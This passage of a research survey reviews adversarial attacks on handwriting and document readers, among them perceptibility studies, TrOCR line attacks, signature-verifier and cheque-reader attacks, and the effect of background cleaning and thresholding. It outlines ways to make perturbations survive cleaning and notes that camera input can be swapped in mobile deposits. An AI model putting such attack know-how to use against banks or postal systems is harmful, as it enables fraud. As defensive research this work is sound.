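The gap also appears in recent attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a study in which ten participants each saw 40 images from four attacks on models that interpret pictures, all with the same L∞ budget of 16 levels. They picked AnyAttack's images as altered 84 per cent of the time, SSA-CWA's 54 per cent, and those of the other two attacks about 30 per cent. These figures rank the attacks but don't measure detection rates, because all 40 images were altered, while participants were told that half were and had to choose 20. The four percentages therefore had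 to average 50.

A separate test in the same paper mixed 25 altered and 25 clean images without showing the originals. Participants identified 42 per cent of the altered images at a budget of 16 levels and 27 per cent at 8. To tell whether they could see the changes, one would have to subtract the share of clean images they also called altered.

Where a change is placed can greatly affect how easily people see it. *IAP* (2025) tests an attack that confines its changes to a patch and chooses the patch's position and colours to make it hard to see. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with clean ones. They correctly identified 4.2 per cent of the patches from this attack and 94.5 per cent of those from a standard attack.

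### Noticed but taken for natural

All these studies measure whether people can see a change or how bad it looks. The argument for adversarial ink is that a clerk may see a pale patch but blame the pen. The JND estimates suggest that people would see the patch, so the argument depends on whether they would blame the pen for it.

A change can also look natural yet be large under either measure. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, point out that people hardly notice a small shift of the whole image, although it is large in an Lp norm. Its size is infinite under the relative per-pixel bound, because moving a digit sideways by one pixel puts ink on pixels that were blank.

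The user study in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) comes closer to testing whether viewers suspect that an image has been altered. Its attack changes the lighting in a photograph, which people may see without suspecting anything. Participants looked at 100 images for two seconds each, 25 originals and 25 from each of three attacks, and scored the artefacts from 1 to 5. They found the lighting attack less noticeable than the other two. But participants who are asked to score artefacts already know that something may be wrong with the picture.

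The same difficulty affects detection surveys. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people first saw an unaltered image and a heavily altered one, then judged whether 50 other images had been altered. This is a sensible way to measure what people can detect when they look for alterations, but it would underestimate how many blotchy digits get past someone who is just reading a form.

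### An experiment on ink

A study of the ink claim would need real bad handwriting for comparison. Researchers could collect digits from failing pens, rough paper and worn photocopiers, and process them in the same way as the clean digits. The altered images would come from Algorithms 2, 3 and 4, and from a version of Algorithm 4 that caps relative changes, which Beerens and Higham did not try. All four attacks would use the same originals and target classes, and each would make the smallest change it can find that fools the classifier.

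Participants would begin with an ordinary data-entry task, typing the digit in each image and sending back any image that looks damaged or tampered with. Nobody would mention attacks. This task would measure whether people accept the altered digits. Participants would then explain why they sent images back. Finally, they would see altered digits beside the originals and look for differences, to measure whether people notice the change.

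*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating adversarial images with human observers, includes useful precautions for the detection part. Every participant rates both real and adversarial images on a five-point scale instead of answering yes or no. Anyone who fails at least two of the six attention checks counts as inattentive.

The study also needs enough judgements to detect a difference. Suppose people send back 10 per cent of the genuinely blotchy digits and 15 per cent of the altered ones. Detecting this difference four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about 680 judgements of each kind of digit. Forty people who each judge 20 images of each kind would provide 800, but more would be safer because judgements by the same person aren't independent.

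Beerens and Higham would be right if participants accepted Algorithm 4's digits about as often as the genuinely blotchy ones and rejected many more of Algorithm 2's. If the capped version did no better than Algorithm 4, the clean background would explain the result, and proportional limits would make no visible difference. People might also accept the smeared backgrounds, since dirty scanners and bad photocopies are familiar too. Then keeping the background clean would force the attacker to make larger changes without making the digits more believable.

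A second round should repeat the comparison with all perturbations at the same relative 2-norm, because Algorithm 4 is at a disadvantage in the first round, where it needs larger changes to fool the classifier. A bank or a post office could use the first round to learn which attack is more dangerous in practice, and researchers could use the second to learn whether a change of a given size is easier to accept in the ink than on the paper. Both rounds should show the digits as dark ink on white and in MNIST's original white on black, since the JND formula predicts that a faint background haze is much easier to see on white.

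## Handwriting, cheques and scanned documents

In the abstract of *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham claim that changes to the ink alone could alter how a machine reads signatures, postcodes, dates and numerical quantities. Their experiments use single MNIST digits, and they list attacks on signatures, postcodes, dates, cheques and entire documents as future work. Other researchers have attacked signature verifiers and cheque readers, though mostly without restricting the changes to the ink. None of the studies below tests attacks on postcodes or dates.

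### Lines of handwriting

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham (2023) moved from digits to whole lines of text. They attacked TrOCR, a network that transcribes an image of one line token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. They used the smallest version, with 62 million parameters, and the IAM handwriting test set, which has 1,861 images of text by 128 writers.

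For untargeted attacks, Beerens and Higham measured the character error rate, which is the number of character substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to recover the correct text, divided by the length of that text. The rate can exceed 1. If a machine reads "cat" as "dogged", recovering "cat" takes three substitutions and three deletions, so the rate is 2. The attacks raised the average rate above 1 with perturbations of less than 1 per cent in relative 2-norm, which they judged invisible. In one example, a perturbation of 0.1 per cent turned "Thetans" into "Rhetau", and at 1 per cent the output no longer matched the line at all.

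The targeted attacks had to replace one randomly chosen token with the token that the network ranked tenth in that position, and leave the rest of the line correct. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 25.7 per cent of the images, with perturbations of about 0.3 per cent. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 8.5 per cent and the backward error attack on 8.4 per cent. In a demonstration on a scanned sentence, an attack changed "A robot may not injure a human being" to "A robot may now injure a human being". One wrong token can therefore matter more than a line of nonsense, because a clerk would probably notice the nonsense.

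The backward error attack was a version of Algorithm 2 with only five iterations and no limits on pixel values. It did no better than a one-step attack, which is more evidence that solving the linearised problem exactly doesn't guarantee a strong attack on the real network.

Beerens and Higham mention hiding a perturbation in the ink as one form of disguise, then choose the L2 norm to measure perturbations without explaining why. Their study shows that a handwriting recognition system is vulnerable to very small changes, but it does not show whether an attacker could confine those changes to the strokes.

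The percentages also aren't comparable with those for MNIST. If the scans store white paper as values near 1, the paper accounts for most of ‖x‖₂. On an image with one-tenth black ink and nine-tenths white paper, a change of 0.3 per cent would be 0.9 per cent relative to the ink. The change is tiny in either case, since no pixel value exceeds 1 and the root-mean-square change is therefore at most 0.003, or about 0.8 of one grey level out of 255. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round away every change smaller than half a level, but the tests fed unrounded values to the network.

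### What document software does to the changes

Many systems process a scan before reading it. Background cleaning sets every pixel with less ink than a threshold to blank and leaves the rest unchanged. Binarisation, or conversion to black and white, also sets the rest to full ink. The table shows how these processes affect four changes when 0 is blank paper, 1 is full ink and the threshold is 0.5.

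| Change in the amount of ink | After background cleaning | After conversion to black and white |
|---|---|---|
| Haze on blank paper, 0 to 0.1 | 0, no effect | 0, no effect |
| Fading inside a stroke, 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 1, no effect |
| Fading at a grey edge, 0.55 to 0.45 | 0 instead of 0.55 | 0 instead of 1 |
| Dark dot on blank paper, 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 instead of 0 | 1 instead of 0 |

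Cleaning thus gives the attacker a practical reason to alter the inked pixels, even if nobody looks at the image. Conversion to black and white removes most of this advantage, because a change has no effect unless it moves a pixel across the threshold.

Under the relative per-pixel bound, few pixels can cross the threshold t. A pixel can fall below t only if its value is less than t/(1 − ε), and can rise to t only if its value is at least t/(1 + ε). For t = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, these limits are 0.625 and 0.417. Only grey pixels between these limits can cross, and in handwriting they lie mostly at the edges of strokes. A full-ink pixel, with value 1, could fall below the threshold only if ε were above 0.5.

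The threshold may also depend on the image. Otsu's method, a common way to choose it, picks the value that best separates the light pixels from the dark ones. If all the ink on a blank background fades by 30 per cent, the threshold falls by about 30 per cent too, and the black-and-white image stays the same. An attack must therefore fade the ink unevenly, changing some edge pixels much more than their neighbours.

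### Signatures

A signature verifier compares a signature with known examples and accepts or rejects it. An attacker may want it to accept a forgery or to reject a genuine signature, for example to block a payment. Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira tried both attacks on four datasets, with a separate classifier for each person, in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (2019). They then cleaned the background of the altered images with Otsu's method and checked whether the attacks still worked.

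The next table gives the results for genuine signatures. The ranges cover two types of classifier, both of which use features from SigNet, a neural network for signatures. Noise is the root-mean-square change in grey levels, which is the L2 length divided by √n. Some noise figures come from a very similar run of the same attack.

| Attack and network | Noise | Rejected before cleaning | Rejected after cleaning |
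|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, ordinary training | about 4 | 100% | 86–89% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ordinary training | about 1.4 | 100% | 18–22% |
| Simulated annealing, ordinary training | about 5.4 | 97–98% | 0–1% |
| Decision-based, ordinary training | about 3.1 | 99–100% | 1–2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, adversarial training | about 3.3 | 100% | 76–77% |

The norm of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether an attack survives thresholding. Simulated annealing made the largest changes and lost nearly all its success, while the fast gradient attack made smaller changes and kept most of its success. Hafemann and colleagues suggest that the annealing and decision-based attacks, which don't use gradients, make small changes to random pixels at each step. Gradient attacks can make larger changes to the few pixels that matter most, and these changes are more likely to end up above the threshold.

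Adversarial training forced the Carlini–Wagner attack to make larger changes, but many more of those changes survived cleaning. A bank that combined the two defences would still misclassify about three-quarters of the attacked signatures, compared with about one-fifth if it used cleaning alone. This comparison favours the defender, because the attacks didn't take cleaning into account. Hafemann and colleagues warn that cleaning is not a robust defence, since an attacker who knows the threshold can limit the attack to changes that exceed it.

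Before cleaning, the Carlini–Wagner attack got the ordinarily trained system to accept nearly all forgeries. After cleaning, it succeeded with only 12 to 14 per cent of skilled forgeries, which imitate the real signature, and with none of the random forgeries, which are other people's signatures.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing the ink argument in *Black-box Attack against Handwritten Signature Verification with Region-restricted Adversarial Perturbations*. They allowed changes only in the strokes and searched for the best positions and intensities without using gradients. The attack succeeded 92.1 per cent of the time against a leading verifier. It also worked after background cleaning, which Li and colleagues say stops almost all earlier attacks on signatures. *DR-SigAttack*, a preprint on the same problem, also starts from the weakness of traditional attacks against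 defences, and proposes an attack designed to withstand those defences.

This is good support for the practical value of leaving the background alone, though not for proportional limits.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method*, compared projected gradient descent on the whole image with the same attack restricted to the foreground, which they defined as pixels with values above 155 out of 255. The table shows how often the attacks caused genuine signatures to be rejected. CEDAR is an English-language dataset, and BHSig260-B contains signatures in Bengali script.

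| L∞ budget | Dataset | Whole image | Foreground only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | CEDAR | 0.07% | 100% |
| 0.05 | BHSig260-B | 68.42% | 72.60% |
| 0.3 | CEDAR | 44.57% | 100% |
| 0.3 | BHSig260-B | 100% | 20.34% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that restricting changes to the foreground makes the attack more effective. Three of the four comparisons support this, but the results reflect the search algorithm more than the effect of confining changes to the ink. The jump from 0.07 to 100 per cent means that the unrestricted search missed attacks that were available to it. The foreground search also missed available attacks on the Bengali signatures, where a sixfold larger budget cut its success from 72.60 to 20.34 per cent. The restriction can't make the classifier more vulnerable, though it may help a simple algorithm find a good direction.

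Neither version got a single forgery accepted. A different method, by Guo and colleagues, got forgeries accepted for 99.7 per cent of the pairs in CEDAR and 82.9 per cent in BHSig260-B. It imitates the style of the target's handwriting and penalises the sum of the absolute changes, but does not hold the background fixed. It needs full access to the network and a clear example of the target's signature.

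### Cheques and printed words

Cheque readers typically convert the image to black and white, so gradual changes in shade have little effect. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) introduces an attack called SCAR, which flips one pixel at a time, choosing the flip that most reduces the system's confidence in the correct answer. To make the flips less visible, SCAR allows them only where black meets white, so a stroke gets a slightly rougher edge instead of specks beside it.

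On MNIST digits converted to black and white, a version of the attack without the edge rule made a convolutional network misclassify 80 per cent of the images by flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels. Adding the edge rule barely increased the number of flips. Flipping one pixel also made Tesseract, a widely used open-source text reader, return a different English word for about half of 100 printed four-letter words.

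Such fragility isn't inevitable in black-and-white images. Balkanski and colleagues prove that there is a linear classifier with m classes for which at least one image in every class withstands d/4 − √(2d log m)/2 pixel flips, where d is the number of pixels. With ten classes and images the size of MNIST's, that is about 166 flips. However, the proof uses random weights, so the classifier doesn't read digits.

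Real cheques have another safeguard, because the amount appears once in numbers and once in words. A separate model reads each, and the system flags the cheque if the readings differ. Balkanski and colleagues licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks, and tried to make both models read the same wrong amount. They succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1 per cent. With so few cheques, the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 25 per cent. The system read one cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80 per cent confidence in both the numbers and the words.

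In the successes where both models had at least 50 per cent confidence, the attack flipped an average of 12 pixels in the number and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. It needed roughly 1,600 queries for the number and 8,800 for the words, and each query had to return the software's confidence.

The usual measures describe these changes badly. Flipping twelve pixels gives an L2 norm of √12 ≈ 3.5 and an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. If ink is stored as 1 and white as 0, erasing a pixel is a relative change of 100 per cent and adding one is an infinite relative change. Counting flipped pixels, with a tolerance of 1 at the edges of strokes and 0 elsewhere, fits the attack better. SCAR can add ink to white pixels next to a stroke, so its success isn't evidence that removing ink alone would be enough.

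### Newer document readers

Some recent systems skip the separate text-reading step. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) presents forgeries against models that answer questions about a document directly from its image. Such a model may receive the grey values that binarisation would destroy, which would make subtle ink changes more useful to an attacker again. But these models often resize the page, which can blur away a fine pattern.

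Current attacks still use global norms. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only the text a vision-language model returns, and limits the perturbation in L∞, so the blank paper may change as much as the ink. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026) studies perturbations disguised as watermarks, which people can see but may expect to find on a document. The study includes people's judgements of whether the documents and watermarks are readable.

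Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, changed not only pixels but also the recognised text and the boxes that mark its position on the page. Across four datasets and six families of models, attacks on whole lines and attacks that combined all three kinds of change did the most damage. A system that resists ink changes could therefore still fail when its record of the layout is wrong.

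*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) cites successful attacks on signature verifiers and on character readers in several languages. These attacks concern images of finished writing. Online handwriting, which a device records as a sequence of pen movements, has no background, so there is no choice between altering the ink and altering the paper.

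### What a physical test would need

The attacks on TrOCR, the cheque software and Hafemann and colleagues' verifiers all altered digital images. On paper, the attacker's options depend on who produces the document. An attacker who prints a whole invoice can make parts of a digit paler. One who prints over an existing signature can only add ink, and this restriction raised the noise by 50 per cent in early experiments by Hafemann and colleagues. Algorithm 4 in *Adversarial Ink* works mainly by removing ink, so it would be better suited to the invoice. Under a relative bound, overprinting could do little except darken grey ink.

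Printers and scanners would then distort the changes. Many printers produce grey as a pattern of black dots, and a scanner averages over small areas, so a pixel that should be 20 per cent paler than its neighbour may scan as almost the same shade. Hafemann and colleagues note that printed attacks have fooled classifiers of other kinds of images, but often need more noise to survive slight rotations and shifts. They also warn that rounding to whole grey levels weakens an attack, although a slow pixel-by-pixel search can repair the attack.

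A convincing test would print four versions of each real form or cheque: the original, one with adversarial changes in the ink, one with adversarial changes anywhere, and one with random ink changes of the same size as the adversarial ones. Researchers would use several printers, papers, scanners and phone cameras, and design the attacks to withstand the expected distortions. They would save the image after each step (scanning, cleaning, thresholding, cropping and resizing) to find where each attack fails.

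An attack should count as successful only if the complete system accepts the wrong result. For a cheque, this means that both amounts agree and no clerk rejects it. For a postcode, the software may also check the name of the town. The unaltered copies are needed for comparison because scanning alone causes errors. If the system misreads 3 per cent of the originals and 5 per cent of the altered copies, the attack accounts for only 2 percentage points.

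Mobile deposits need a separate test because an attacker can replace the phone's camera input with an image file, which Balkanski and colleagues describe as easy on Android. The perturbation is then never printed or photographed, but it still has to survive any cleaning and thresholding in the bank's software.
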